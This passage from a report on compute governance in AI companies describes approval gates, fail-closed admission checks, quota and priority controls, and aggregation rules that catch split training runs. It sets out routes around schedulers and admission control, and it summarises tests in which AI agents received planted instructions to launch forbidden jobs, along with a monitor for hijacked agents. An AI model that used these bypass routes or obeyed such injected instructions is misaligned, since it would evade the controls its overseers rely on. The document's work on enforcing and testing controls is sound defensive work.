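Holding an unapproved job lets it stay in the queue, so the team doesn't have to submit it again after getting approval, as it would if the scheduler had rejected the job. In Slurm, users can lift holds they place themselves, but only an administrator can lift a hold placed by an administrator. An approval service could place an administrative hold on each large job and remove it once someone approves the job. The service would then have an administrator's powers over jobs, so the company would have to guard it as closely as it guards the scheduler.

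Administrators can also set Slurm limits for each account, which usually represents a team or project, and for each "quality of service", a category of job with its own priority and limits. The company might cap ordinary jobs at 128 chips and reserve a separate category for larger approved jobs. Slurm applies these limits only if administrators have turned enforcement on.

### Checks and waiting jobs in Kubernetes

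In Kubernetes, requests to create, change or delete anything go to a central program called the API server. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that admission control examines these requests. The server can apply a written policy itself or send a message, called a webhook, to ask a separate program for a decision. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* distinguishes webhooks that can alter a request from those that only validate it. Alterations come first, so the approval check should be a validating webhook, which receives the final version of the job.

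A webhook has to answer within seconds, so it can check for an existing approval but can't wait for a person to give one. The example configuration in *failing closed*, part of the documentation for the Kubernetes policy tool Gatekeeper, allows three seconds.

Kueue solves this problem by letting jobs wait. Kueue's *Admission* describes two phases. Kueue first reserves quota for the job and then waits for any additional checks that the operators have configured. A check can depend on an outside controller, a program that the company writes itself, and Kueue's *Develop an AdmissionCheck Controller* explains how to build one. For the medical run, this controller would look for a signed approval and report one of the four states in Kueue's *Admission Check*:

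- **Pending** means that the check has not finished, so the job waits.
- **Ready** means that the job has passed this check. Kueue starts it once every other check has passed too.
- **Retry** means that the job cannot pass at the moment. Kueue releases its quota and tries again later.
- **Rejected** means that the job will not pass soon. Kueue deactivates it.

A pending job keeps its reserved quota. If the approver answers after ten hours, the medical run could keep 10,240 GPU-hours from other teams, worth about $31,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The controller can avoid this by reporting Retry, with a delay of, say, ten minutes, until the approval arrives. Alternatively, the company can use the gate described in Kueue's *Labels and Annotations*, which stops a job from reserving quota. Users can add the gate only when they create the job, but they can remove it later. Someone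 who can edit the job may therefore be able to remove the gate, so the company should use it to save capacity and still rely on the admission check for enforcement.

If an admission check is missing or its controller is not active, Kueue makes the whole queue inactive, so the failure does not let unapproved jobs through. Other parts of the default setup need tightening:

- **Jobs outside the queue.** An administrator can divide a Kubernetes cluster into named areas called namespaces. Under the policy in Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy*, Kubernetes rejects jobs that do not name a queue, but only in namespaces that an administrator has labelled. The setting in Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName* is safer, because it suspends such jobs everywhere except in two system namespaces. A new namespace is then covered even if nobody remembers to label it.
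- **Jobs that do not state their size.** Kueue counts a job that requests no resources as using none, and it can currently admit some jobs without an assigned type of machine before a queue-wide check has passed. Kueue provides a policy that rejects jobs with no stated resources. An AI company should also require them to state a number of chips.
- **Inference services.** Kueue's example policy on queue names covers two kinds of batch job. Companies often run deployed models as continuous services, which Kubernetes treats as a different kind of object, so the company has to add those to the policy.
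- **Jobs already running.** Adding a new check does not stop jobs that Kueue has already admitted. On the day the rule takes effect, someone should review the large jobs still running.

### Verifying a signed approval

The gate below could run in Slurm's controller or in Kueue's outside controller. It returns START, HOLD or REFUSE.

```
decide(job, approval, now):
    if job.chips or job.hours is missing:              REFUSE
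    if job is below every threshold
       and opens no protected weights:                 START
    if there is no approval:                           HOLD

    if no listed approver signed the approval:         REFUSE
    if approval.approver == job.requester:             REFUSE
    if approval.requester != job.requester:            REFUSE
    if approval.job_hash != hash of the job's contents: REFUSE
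    if job.chips > approval.max_chips:                 REFUSE
    if job.hours > approval.hours_left:                REFUSE
    if this is the first start
       and now > approval.start_by:                    REFUSE

    subtract job.hours from approval.hours_left
    START
```

The gate takes the requester's identity from the scheduler's login records, because anyone could type another person's name into the job. It also builds the job's hash from the code, settings, data and starting weights that the job will use. Programs on clusters are usually packaged as container images. People often refer to an image by a label such as "latest", which can later point to a different program, so the job should identify the image by its hash instead.

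The gate subtracts the job's hours from the approval before the job starts, so the medical team can't use one approval to run two copies at once. If the run fails after 20 hours, the gate returns the unused 52 hours. On a restart, it accepts the latest checkpoint in place of the original weights.

The approver signs with a private key, and the gate needs only the matching public key to verify the signature. A public key cannot create signatures, so someone who broke into the gate could not forge the approver's. They might still add a new name to the list of approvers. The list therefore needs the same protection as the gate's code.

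### When the approval service is down

A check "fails open" if jobs can start while it is unavailable, and "fails closed" if they cannot. Kubernetes (2022) points out that failing closed prevents an attacker from bypassing a check by disabling it, but can disrupt the cluster. It suggests that critical checks fail closed and less critical ones fail open.

For large training runs, failing closed risks less than failing open. Suppose the approval service is down for two hours. If the gate fails closed, the medical run starts two hours late and leaves at most 2,048 GPU-hours idle, worth about $6,100. If it fails open, someone could start an unapproved run of 73,728 GPU-hours, which might continue long after the service came back.

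Signed approvals make outages of the approval service less disruptive because the gate can verify them without contacting the service. Jobs that already have an approval can still start, as can jobs too small to need one. A deployed model can also restart after a power cut if the company stores the approval with the model. However, notice that someone has withdrawn an approval may not reach the gate during an outage, which is another reason for approvals to expire within days.

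Failing closed can also prevent a Kubernetes cluster from repairing itself. Gatekeeper calls this an "admission deadlock". For example, the cluster might have to add a machine before it can restart the webhook, but be unable to add one until the webhook is running. A company can avoid this by running the check on separate machines, or by exempting the few system programs that the cluster needs for recovery. Ordinary users must not be able to run jobs under that exemption.

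### Closing other routes to the chips

Even a correct gate stops a person acting alone only if no chip can be reached except through the scheduler and the requester does not administer the scheduler or the approval service. Changing the rules must also require two people, and the approved limits must continue to apply after the job starts.

An engineer who could log in to the medical run's 128 machines as an administrator might use all 1,024 chips without submitting a job. According to the Kubernetes security documentation, several parts of a cluster, including the software on each machine and the database that stores the cluster's state, can accept instructions that bypass admission control. Some of these instructions do not appear in the audit log. The documentation recommends restricting who can log in to the machines, particularly as an administrator, and limiting network access to these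 components. Slurm includes an optional module that blocks users from logging in to a machine where they have no job running.

The company should also look for work that its scheduler did not start. Every few minutes, software can measure how busy each chip is, compare that activity with the list of scheduled jobs, and alert the security team to any difference. This detects misuse only after it has begun, but it also covers routes around the scheduler that the operators forgot to close.

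A researcher who can rent 1,000 chips on the company's cloud account can also bypass the scheduler, which doesn't control machines outside the company's own cluster by default. To prevent this, the company can set the chip quota on individual accounts to zero and require a central team to connect any rented machines to the scheduler.

### Withholding keys from unapproved jobs

Encrypting the company's weights and data limits what someone can do with chips obtained without approval. When the medical run starts, its machines would send the approval to a key service. The service would verify it, confirm that the job is running on the approved machines, and only then release the keys to the starting weights and the four datasets. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg similarly gives identity credentials only to jobs that pass its check.

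*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable governments, would go further. It calls for two people to authorise critical operations on protected models and their keys. Only tested and signed code could run on systems with direct access to the weights. Chips would also have to prove cryptographically that they were genuine and running authorised firmware before receiving sensitive data.

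Current hardware does not fully support this design. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend partly on the machine's main processor, and that commercial designs do not protect against physical attacks. They expect chip makers to need years to develop the missing features. A company can still run a key service now, but an administrator of the machine might be able to copy the weights after the job decrypts them.

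Withholding keys cannot stop someone from training a new model from scratch on public data, so the company still has to control the chips.

### Separating requesters from administrators

If the engineer who wants to start the medical run also administers Slurm, they can remove the hold. An administrator of the approval service might mark a request as approved without asking anybody.

Signed approvals remove most of the risk posed by the approval service. If each approver signs with a private key kept on a separate hardware device, the service's administrators can delete or delay approvals but cannot forge them. In Kueue, the company should also let only the approval controller's account change the admission check's state, since anyone else who could set it to Ready could release a job.

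The scheduler's administrators are harder to constrain because they can replace the check that holds unapproved jobs. The company can forbid them to submit research jobs from their administrative accounts, and require a colleague to approve each administrative session. It can also have a different team run the key service, so that an administrator who released an unapproved job would still lack the keys to the company's weights.

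A small company may not have enough specialists for three separate teams. Two people could instead share administration of the scheduler, using time-limited sessions logged on a system that neither controls.

### Two people for changes to the rules

Slurm tries to reload the submission script for every job, so an edit can take effect on the next submission without a restart. The company should therefore require a second person to review every edit to the script, and allow only its deployment system to install the edited version. The same rules should cover the list of approvers, the exempt namespaces and the quotas.

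Kubernetes has a related weakness, because administrators can normally change or delete admission policies through the same API server that the policies protect. Kubernetes (2026) describes a feature in version 1.36 that loads policies from files on disk. Nobody can remove these policies through the API server, and they can prevent changes to other policies. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the policies apply from the moment the server starts. The feature is an early version and is off by default.

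An administrator of the machine that runs the server could still edit the files. The feature therefore reduces the number of people who can change the rules, but the company still needs a second person to approve access to that machine.

### Limits that continue after launch

Slurm ends a job at its time limit unless someone has extended the limit. Kueue can evict a running job if the outside controller changes the job's check from Ready to Rejected, so the controller could stop the medical run when its approved hours ran out or an approver withdrew consent. The controller should give the job a few minutes to save a checkpoint first.

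A job's size can change too. A 2026 pre-release version of Kueue fixed a defect that had allowed one type of job to grow beyond the quota reserved for it. A company can guard against such defects by regularly comparing the number of chips each job is using with the number approved.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) presents a system for AI agents that submit high-performance computing (HPC) jobs with a researcher's credentials. The system controls both the launch and the running job. A launch gate checks each command against a written policy on which programs an agent may run and how large its jobs may be, and it rejects any launch command it cannot fully interpret. The gate does not use another AI model to make decisions, so an auditor can later work out from the policy why it allowed a job.

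After launch, a supervising program runs alongside each process in the job. The process needs a lease, a temporary permission that a group of coordinating computers keeps renewing. In the tests, each lease lasted six to ten seconds. If there are four coordinators, three must agree. The supervisor pauses the process when its lease runs out and kills it if the machine's security device reports tampering.

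Metere tested the gate with 16 agents and planted instructions in four of them to start forbidden jobs. Over five runs, the gate denied all 24 forbidden launches and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. In other tests, two of the four coordinators colluded but could not release a job. In one case, the system expelled them because they had signed contradictory records. In the other, they refused to cooperate, and all 16 processes paused. Supervision added about three seconds to a job's start and did not measurably slow its calculations.

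The launch tests covered an easy case. Every legitimate launch ran the same program as a single process, while the forbidden ones included a job with 64 processes and one sent to a scheduler that the agents were not allowed to use. The results show that the gate can apply a clear rule reliably, but provide little evidence about how it handles jobs that are harder to classify. The tests also used one machine, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and attacks that followed fixed scripts. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that sells the system's security device.

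The system also does not check whether an allowed job does the right thing. In the most successful of three complete runs, only five of the 16 agents reported a correct result. The supervisor normally runs under the same account as the job, so that account can stop the supervisor unless the operators set up a separate one.

Metere's gate enforces a policy without requiring a second person's approval. A company could add approval by making a valid signature one of the policy's conditions. It could also copy the gate's trial mode, which records what the gate would have refused but blocks nothing. This would help the company find mistakes in the rules before enforcing them.

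### Interference with jobs already running

In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the incident had not affected its commercial products or its large language models, and disputed online claims that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars.

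A launch check does not address this kind of harm, because the training jobs that the intern disrupted may all have been legitimate, and a second person could have approved every one. To protect a running job, the company has to stop other people from altering its code, data and checkpoints. It can store approved code and data as read-only copies, give each job its own account, and require another person's approval before anyone outside the project gets access to its files.

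Monitoring can catch some of what these restrictions miss. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system built to detect AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Each agent's job has a signed profile listing the files, network addresses and tools it may use, and its limits on data, memory and running time. Software on each machine records what the agent does and sends signed evidence to a central verifier every second. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, suspend it through Slurm, or end it and cancel its credentials.

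In tests on one machine, AEGIS detected four types of attack in all three trials of each, typically after half a second. It raised no false alarms on a separate set of 42 legitimate actions. The delay depends mainly on how often the system sends evidence, and rose to five seconds when Li and colleagues set the interval to ten seconds. Some data escaped before each detection, typically no more than about 500 bytes.

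A company could write such a profile from the approved request. The profile would allow the medical run to read its four datasets, write to its one output folder and run for 72 hours. If the run tried to open another team's checkpoints, AEGIS could suspend it within about a second. In a case like ByteDance's, this would help only if the person interfered from a monitored job whose profile excluded the files involved.

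Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS cannot prevent the first step of an attack, only contain what follows. It also relies on the operating system, the monitoring software and the scheduler being trustworthy, so an administrator who controlled them could defeat it. In worst-case tests, monitoring made files take 24% longer to open and 28% longer to read. The effect on a whole job is probably much smaller, but a company should measure it on training runs that read data constantly.

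## Changing quotas, priorities and reserved capacity

Whoever sets or raises a team's quota approves in advance every later job that fits within it, usually without knowing what those jobs will do.

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google's scheduler, Borg, used quotas. A quota capped the resources that a user's jobs could request at once at a given priority, typically for a period of months. For example, a user might have 20 tebibytes of memory at production priority until the end of July. Borg immediately rejected any job that lacked enough quota. Google allocated quotas outside Borg, as part of planning its data centre capacity, so how well Borg's check worked depended on the controls on that process.

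These advance approvals can allow a lot of computing. A team that may use 500 chips at once for a 91-day quarter can consume 1,092,000 GPU-hours, almost 15 times as much as the medical training run that needed its own approval. A company can limit the total by capping hours as well as chips. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, Slurm can cap the total chip-minutes a group uses and kill the group's jobs when the group reaches the cap. But Slurm gradually discounts past use, so administrators who want a fixed total have to turn that off.

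Verma and colleagues found that many users bought more quota than they needed, to protect themselves against later shortages. A team with a large unused quota can start a large job at any time, so an approver should compare the team's quota with its actual use last quarter before renewing the quota.

### Priority and preemption

In Borg, quota determines whether a job may join the queue, and priority determines which jobs run first. If a high-priority job doesn't fit, Borg preempts lower-priority jobs, which means it kills them, starting with the lowest priority, and returns them to the queue. Production jobs cannot preempt each other, which prevents most chain reactions of displaced jobs displacing others.

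Google charged its teams more for high-priority quota and never granted more production quota than its machines could supply. Every user had infinite quota at the lowest priority, but their jobs often had to wait because demand for the machines was so high. An AI company that copied this arrangement would need to apply its approval threshold at every priority, because otherwise one researcher could use thousands of idle chips without anyone's approval.

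Schedulers such as Borg can also raise a running job's priority without restarting it, so a company should check changes to jobs as well as launches.

Kueue, the queueing add-on for Kubernetes, lets teams borrow each other's unused quota. In an example from Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas*, a team with a quota of nine processors may borrow six more. A team with a quota of zero can borrow too. An approver therefore needs to see the borrowing limit as well as the quota. *Cluster Queue* also describes a lending limit, which caps how much unused quota a team lends. *Preemption* explains that if the lender needs its capacity back, Kueue can stop jobs from teams that have exceeded their quotas.

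Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* warns that a malicious user who can choose any priority could evict everyone else's jobs. Administrators can prevent this by restricting who may use high priorities. Legitimate preemption can also lose work, because Kubernetes gives a program 30 seconds by default to shut down. A large training run might need longer to save a checkpoint, and would then lose its progress since the previous one. Kubernetes also offers a type of priority that moves a job up the queue without evicting other jobs. A company could make that the normal choice for urgent research and require a second person's approval for the type that evicts.

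Slurm checks a group's cap before it considers preemption, according to the manual quoted in the SchedMD support ticket *Different per-account TRES limits in different QoS*. High priority alone therefore can't take a team past its cap. But the customer who opened the ticket found that a limit set for a category of job overrode the team's own limit. Giving a team access to such a category can have the same effect as raising its cap, and should need the same approval.

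### Moving capacity without starting a job

The table shows five actions that move capacity without launching anything, and who might approve them.

| Action | What changes | Who gives something up | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a team's limit | More of its later jobs can start without review | Teams that share the cluster | The manager of the compute budget and the team losing most |
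| Raising a priority | Its jobs start sooner and may stop others | Teams whose jobs could stop | A cluster manager and the leads of those teams |
| Reserving machines | Nobody else can use them, even if they are idle | Teams that would have used them | A cluster manager and the main team displaced |
| Moving chips from customer service to research | Research grows and the product has less spare capacity | The team that runs the product | That team and a reviewer outside the research project |
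| Adding an outside cloud account | The company gains chips that its scheduler may not control | Usually nobody inside the cluster | Finance and security |

When a request would take chips from another team, that team's agreement is useful because it has a reason to read the request carefully. It knows which customers or deadlines would suffer, and it will want to know why someone else needs the chips more. Anyone who wanted 5,000 chips for a secret project would have to explain the request to a team with reason to challenge it.

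But the team losing chips mainly judges how the change affects its own work. If its chips are idle, it might lend them to a dangerous project. Someone who reviews what the chips will be used for should therefore have to sign too. The company also needs a way to settle disagreements, since a team could refuse to give up chips it no longer needs.

Capacity added through an outside cloud account isn't taken from another team, so no team will notice a loss and report it. The amounts can also be very large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips. Finance staff would notice a contract of that size, but they might not ask who will control the machines, so the security team should approve it too.

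A cancelled or delayed project also frees capacity. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026. When a company does this, approval for the original run should not let its team use the chips for something else.

Ordinary scheduler tools let one administrator make many of these changes. A guide from AWS Labs shows single commands that cap a team at 64 chips or give it access to an "urgent" category. In Slurm, such changes take effect immediately. SchedMD's *User Permissions* explains that Slurm "operators" can change limits, create reservations and appoint other operators. A company can prevent one person from making these changes alone by letting only its approval service make them, and by requiring two people to appoint an operator.

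Smaller changes don't need the same treatment. Slurm lets an account's coordinator divide capacity among its members, but the coordinator can't raise their limits above those of the parent account. A research director could therefore move 50 chips between two projects without a second person's approval, but would need that approval to increase the department's total.

Approvers should see the effect of a change as well as the edited setting. For example, in Slurm, each category of job has a multiplier, and setting it to two raises a limit of 30 processors to 60. Google's engineers can test a change in a simulator that contains a complete copy of Borg's controller code to check, among other things, whether it would evict important jobs. An AI company could attach the results of such a simulation to each request for more quota.

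### Sharing chips between customers and research

A company that serves millions of users needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so many of them may be idle at night. *Preemptible TrainJobs with Kueue, Checkpointing, and Inference Coexistence*, a guide from the software vendor Alauda, describes one way to use them. The inference service owns all the quota, and training jobs borrow whatever is idle and return it when the service needs it.

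If a company had 10,000 GPUs for customers and 3,000 were idle for eight hours a night, lending them to research could provide 24,000 GPU-hours each night. Nobody would have to approve each loan, because the product team would have already agreed to the lending rule and could reclaim its GPUs automatically. Large research jobs on the borrowed GPUs would still need their own approval.

A permanent transfer that lowers the inference service's quota from 10,000 chips to 7,000 ends the service's right to reclaim the other 3,000. Users may not notice until the next busy day, when answers slow down. The product team should therefore agree to the new quota before it takes effect.

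### A weekend at 5,000 chips

Suppose a research team capped at 500 chips wants 4,096 for 48 hours over a weekend. On Friday at 6 p.m., an administrator raises the cap to 5,000. Nobody else has to approve the increase, and the scheduler starts any job that keeps the team within its cap.

The table compares this with an increase that the lending team and an outside reviewer both approve. Their approval covers only the planned run and expires on Monday at 6 a.m.

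| Job | GPU-hours | Only launches checked | Jointly approved increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday: planned training run, 4,096 chips for 48 hours | 196,608 | Starts | Starts |
| Saturday: batch inference, 800 chips for 10 hours | 8,000 | Starts | Waits for its own approval |
| Sunday, 11 p.m.: second training run, 3,000 chips for 14 days | 1,008,000 | Starts | Waits for its own approval |
| Tuesday: fine-tuning, 2,000 chips for 24 hours | 48,000 | Starts if nobody has lowered the cap | Waits, because the cap is 500 again |

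If the company checks only launches, the three extra jobs could use 1,064,000 GPU-hours, more than five times as much as the run that justified the increase. They would cost almost $3.2 million at $3 per GPU-hour. A separate rule requiring approval for any job above 1,000 chips would hold both extra training jobs, but the team could still fill its larger quota with smaller jobs.

Lowering the cap on Monday would not stop the Sunday job. SchedMD states that Slurm doesn't cancel running jobs when an administrator lowers a limit, and Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* notes that quota changes don't affect existing resources. The job could keep its 3,000 chips for almost two more weeks.

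Slurm's reservations are a better way to make the increase expire. The company could reserve the machines from Friday evening to Monday morning and allow the team to exceed its usual cap only within that reservation. Under the default settings in SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*, a job has to fit inside the reserved period. When the period ends, Slurm cancels jobs that are still running and holds those that haven't started. Administrators can relax these rules or extend a reservation, so the same two people should have to approve either change.

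### Allocation committees at public supercomputers

Public supercomputing programmes have long used committees to allocate large amounts of computing time. The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme launched in 2022 with four levels of request, measured in credits that researchers exchange for time on particular machines. Researchers could get up to 400,000 credits with a short project description and up to 1.5 million with a one-page proposal. A review panel assessed requests for up to 3 million, and the programme considered larger ones only twice a year.

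The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme allocates time on some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Researchers usually apply by June, learn the result in November and start in January. Reviewers assess each project's scientific value and whether its software can use the machine well.

An AI company could follow these programmes in reviewing larger requests in more depth and granting time for a fixed period. But a five-month wait would be impractical for most commercial research, and judging scientific merit does not show whether one person could misuse the result. A company might instead have a committee set quotas each quarter and ask two or three of its members to decide urgent requests within a day.

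Some public centres also discourage people from reserving machines just in case. NERSC, a US government supercomputing centre in California, asks for at least a week's notice and deducts the time a reservation is active from the project's compute allocation. If a project reserves two machines for five hours but releases them after three, NERSC deducts six node-hours. An AI company could count reserved hours against a team's quota, even if the chips were idle.

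### How AI companies divide their chips

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between these reassessments, and senior managers decided on the requests.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. About six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never received close to that share and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It dissolved the team in May 2024. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team had received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

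The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One source said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, the team's share in the first year could have been anywhere from 1,000 to 20,000 chips. An enforceable promise would have stated the number and type of chips, the dates, and who had to agree to a reduction.

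Requiring a team's agreement before taking away its capacity would have helped the Superalignment team only a little, because such a rule protects capacity a team already has. The Superalignment team was asking for capacity it had been promised but had not received. Kahn's sources also said the team lost its only effective advocate for compute when its co-leader Ilya Sutskever left. A safety team with a guaranteed quota would depend less on having an influential leader.

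In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covered, as Constantin reported. This measures something different from OpenAI's other 20% figure, and it does not mean that the company spends 20% of all its compute on safety.

For other companies, the public evidence mostly covers broad business divisions. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes some business use of its Gemini models. The rest is split between Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommending content. Outside estimates for Meta in mid-2025 suggested an even split between frontier AI and recommendation systems. Epoch AI calls its estimates of the leading developers' compute tentative. None of these figures separates safety research from other research, so a company could halve its safety teams'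 share without changing the figures.

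## Large runs divided into many small jobs

A threshold that applies to each job separately does not limit how much computing a person can do in total. Suppose a company requires approval above 10,000 GPU-hours. The medical training run needs approval as one job of 73,728 GPU-hours. But the team could submit the same work as eight jobs of 9,216 GPU-hours, each using 128 chips for 72 hours, and the scheduler would start all eight without approval.

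Researchers can divide a large run into small jobs without intending to avoid review. Many clusters limit how long a job may run, so researchers often write training programs that save a checkpoint, stop and continue as a new job. An aggregation rule adds such jobs together and compares their total with the approval threshold.

### Adding up jobs over a window

When a new job arrives, the scheduler calculates a total:

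S = h₀ + (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Here h₀ is the GPU-hours the new job requests. The other terms are the GPU-hours of earlier unapproved jobs in the same group that are still running or ended within the last W days. The scheduler holds the new job if S exceeds the threshold.

If the scheduler totals GPU-hours by project, the first of the eight jobs starts because its 9,216 GPU-hours are below the 10,000 threshold. The second would bring the total to 18,432, so the scheduler holds it for approval. The approver should then ask for the whole plan and decide once on all 73,728 GPU-hours.

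The scheduler should count a job's requested hours before the job starts, as it should when tracking the hours left on an approval. Otherwise, eight jobs that arrived in the same second could each pass because the total would still be zero.

A company should also add up the chips that a group is using at once. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommends that cloud companies estimate both a customer's total computing and the rate at which the customer can compute. The rate can reveal a large run even if the part on each provider or account is too small to exceed a limit on the total.

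The choice of window changes what the rule catches. The table assumes a threshold of 10,000 GPU-hours and eight jobs that each last three days.

| Window | Jobs start a week apart | Jobs start six weeks apart | Most a project could use in a year without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | All eight start | All eight start | About 3,650,000 GPU-hours |
| 7 days | Second job held | All eight start | About 521,000 |
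| 30 days | Second job held | All eight start | About 122,000 |
| 90 days | Second job held | Second job held | About 41,000 |

A longer window catches more split runs, but it also delays more small projects. With a 90-day window, a team running just five GPUs continuously would exceed a threshold of 10,000 GPU-hours. A company could combine two thresholds, such as 10,000 GPU-hours in seven days and 50,000 in 90 days. The windows should roll forward continuously, because a total that resets on the first of each month would not count work done just before the reset together with work done just after it.

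### Deciding which jobs belong together

The total also depends on how the scheduler groups jobs.

| Group | What it adds together | What it misses | Ordinary work it also adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | One person's jobs in every project | A run that colleagues share | A busy engineer's unrelated jobs |
| Project | All of a team's jobs | Work on one model that moves between projects | A team's separate experiments |
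| Starting weights | Every job that begins from the same model | Models trained from scratch | Fine-tuning of the company's main model by many teams |
| Output | Jobs that contribute to the same model or dataset | Results that nobody combines until later | Repeated attempts at the same model |

If eight colleagues on the medical project each start one of the jobs, no person's total exceeds 9,216 GPU-hours, but the project's total exceeds the threshold with the second job. If one person runs the eight jobs under eight different projects, only the total for that person (or for the weights or output) exceeds the threshold. The company should keep several totals and hold a job if any of them is too high. A person's total should include jobs started by AI agents acting for that person.

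Grouping by starting weights needs more care. If 200 researchers each spend 500 GPU-hours fine-tuning the company's main model, the total is 100,000 GPU-hours, but the result is 200 separate models with little training in each. In the medical run, by contrast, each job continues from the model that the previous job produced. The company can tell these cases apart by keeping a running total for every model:

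unreviewed hours in the new model = hours of the job that makes it + unreviewed hours in the model it starts from

Each of the 200 fine-tuned models has a total of 500 hours. The medical model's total reaches 18,432 hours with its second job, even if that job starts a year after the first, because earlier hours count no matter how old they are. The total returns to zero only when someone reviews the model's history and approves further work. If a job combines several models, or trains on text that another model generated, the company should add the hours used to produce every input, counting each earlier job once.

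### Work that divides easily

A batch of inference divides almost perfectly, since 100 small jobs can answer the same 10 million questions as one large job. Training data generation and parameter searches can be divided the same way. In a parameter search, researchers train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the best. Successive fine-tunes have to run in order, but they can be separate jobs weeks apart.

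Much of reinforcement learning also divides easily, because separate machines can produce the model's attempts at each problem. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a project that coordinated more than 800 nodes over the internet to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights.

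Pretraining has been harder to divide. In the conventional method, all the chips combine their updates after every batch of data, so developers put them in one building and connect them with very fast links. But research has given companies less reason to assume that jobs on separate clusters cannot be parts of one pretraining run.

A training method called DiLoCo divides the chips into groups, which *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls "islands". Each island trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. Epoch AI reports that islands could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cut communication by a factor of 500.

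In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced a version of DiLoCo that also keeps training when one group of chips fails or falls behind. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of two to five gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), found performance comparable to conventional training at three model sizes, the largest with 9 billion parameters.

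These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and it is still uncertain how much efficiency a frontier run would lose by being divided. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a run across eight islands instead of one wastes about a third of the compute. It also found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones, but that the compute used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs.

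Companies also have legitimate reasons to divide a run, such as not having enough electricity at any single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread across a dozen sites, though it predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Each site's scheduler might record only part of such a run, so all of them should report GPU-hours to one central record.

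Regulators have a harder task because the jobs may be spread across different cloud companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that a run divided among providers will be difficult to detect unless the providers share information. An AI company is the customer in each case, so it can make reporting to its central record a condition of every rental contract.

### Cash deposits and split purchases

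American banks have applied an aggregation rule for decades. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. If a bank knows that several transactions in one business day are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one. Two $6,000 cash deposits by one customer on the same day therefore need a report.

Adding up a customer's cash deposits over one day misses deposits split across different days. In 1986, Congress passed a separate law, now 31 U.S.C. 5324, that makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade the reporting requirement. Applying this law requires judging the person's purpose, which calculating a daily total does not. An AI company could use the same combination, with software that adds up jobs automatically and a staff rule against deliberately dividing work to avoid review.

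Government purchasing has a similar rule. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation has long forbidden officials to split a purchase merely to stay under the limit above which fuller procedures apply. If the limit is $15,000 and an office needs 30 laptops at $1,000 each, it may not place three $10,000 orders to avoid those procedures, even if three different people place them. Orders are grouped by what the office needs, much as compute jobs can be grouped by their output.

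Such rules are weak if nobody checks them. In 2008, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a sample of government card purchases that, for nearly 41% of purchases, agencies could not show proper authorisation or could not show that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. That figure covers all card purchases, not only split ones, but it suggests how often a second person's check can be missing when software does not require it.

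Enforcement against structuring has often targeted people whose money was legal. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of 278 structuring investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. Some small businesses handle a lot of cash. In 2019, Congress restricted the IRS's power to seize money for structuring alone.

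### When ordinary research exceeds the total

Research also produces many related jobs for innocent reasons. A team searching for good settings might train 40 versions of a small model at 300 GPU-hours each. Under a project limit of 10,000 GPU-hours, the scheduler would hold the 34th job, even though the whole search would use only 12,000 GPU-hours and the team would keep only one model.

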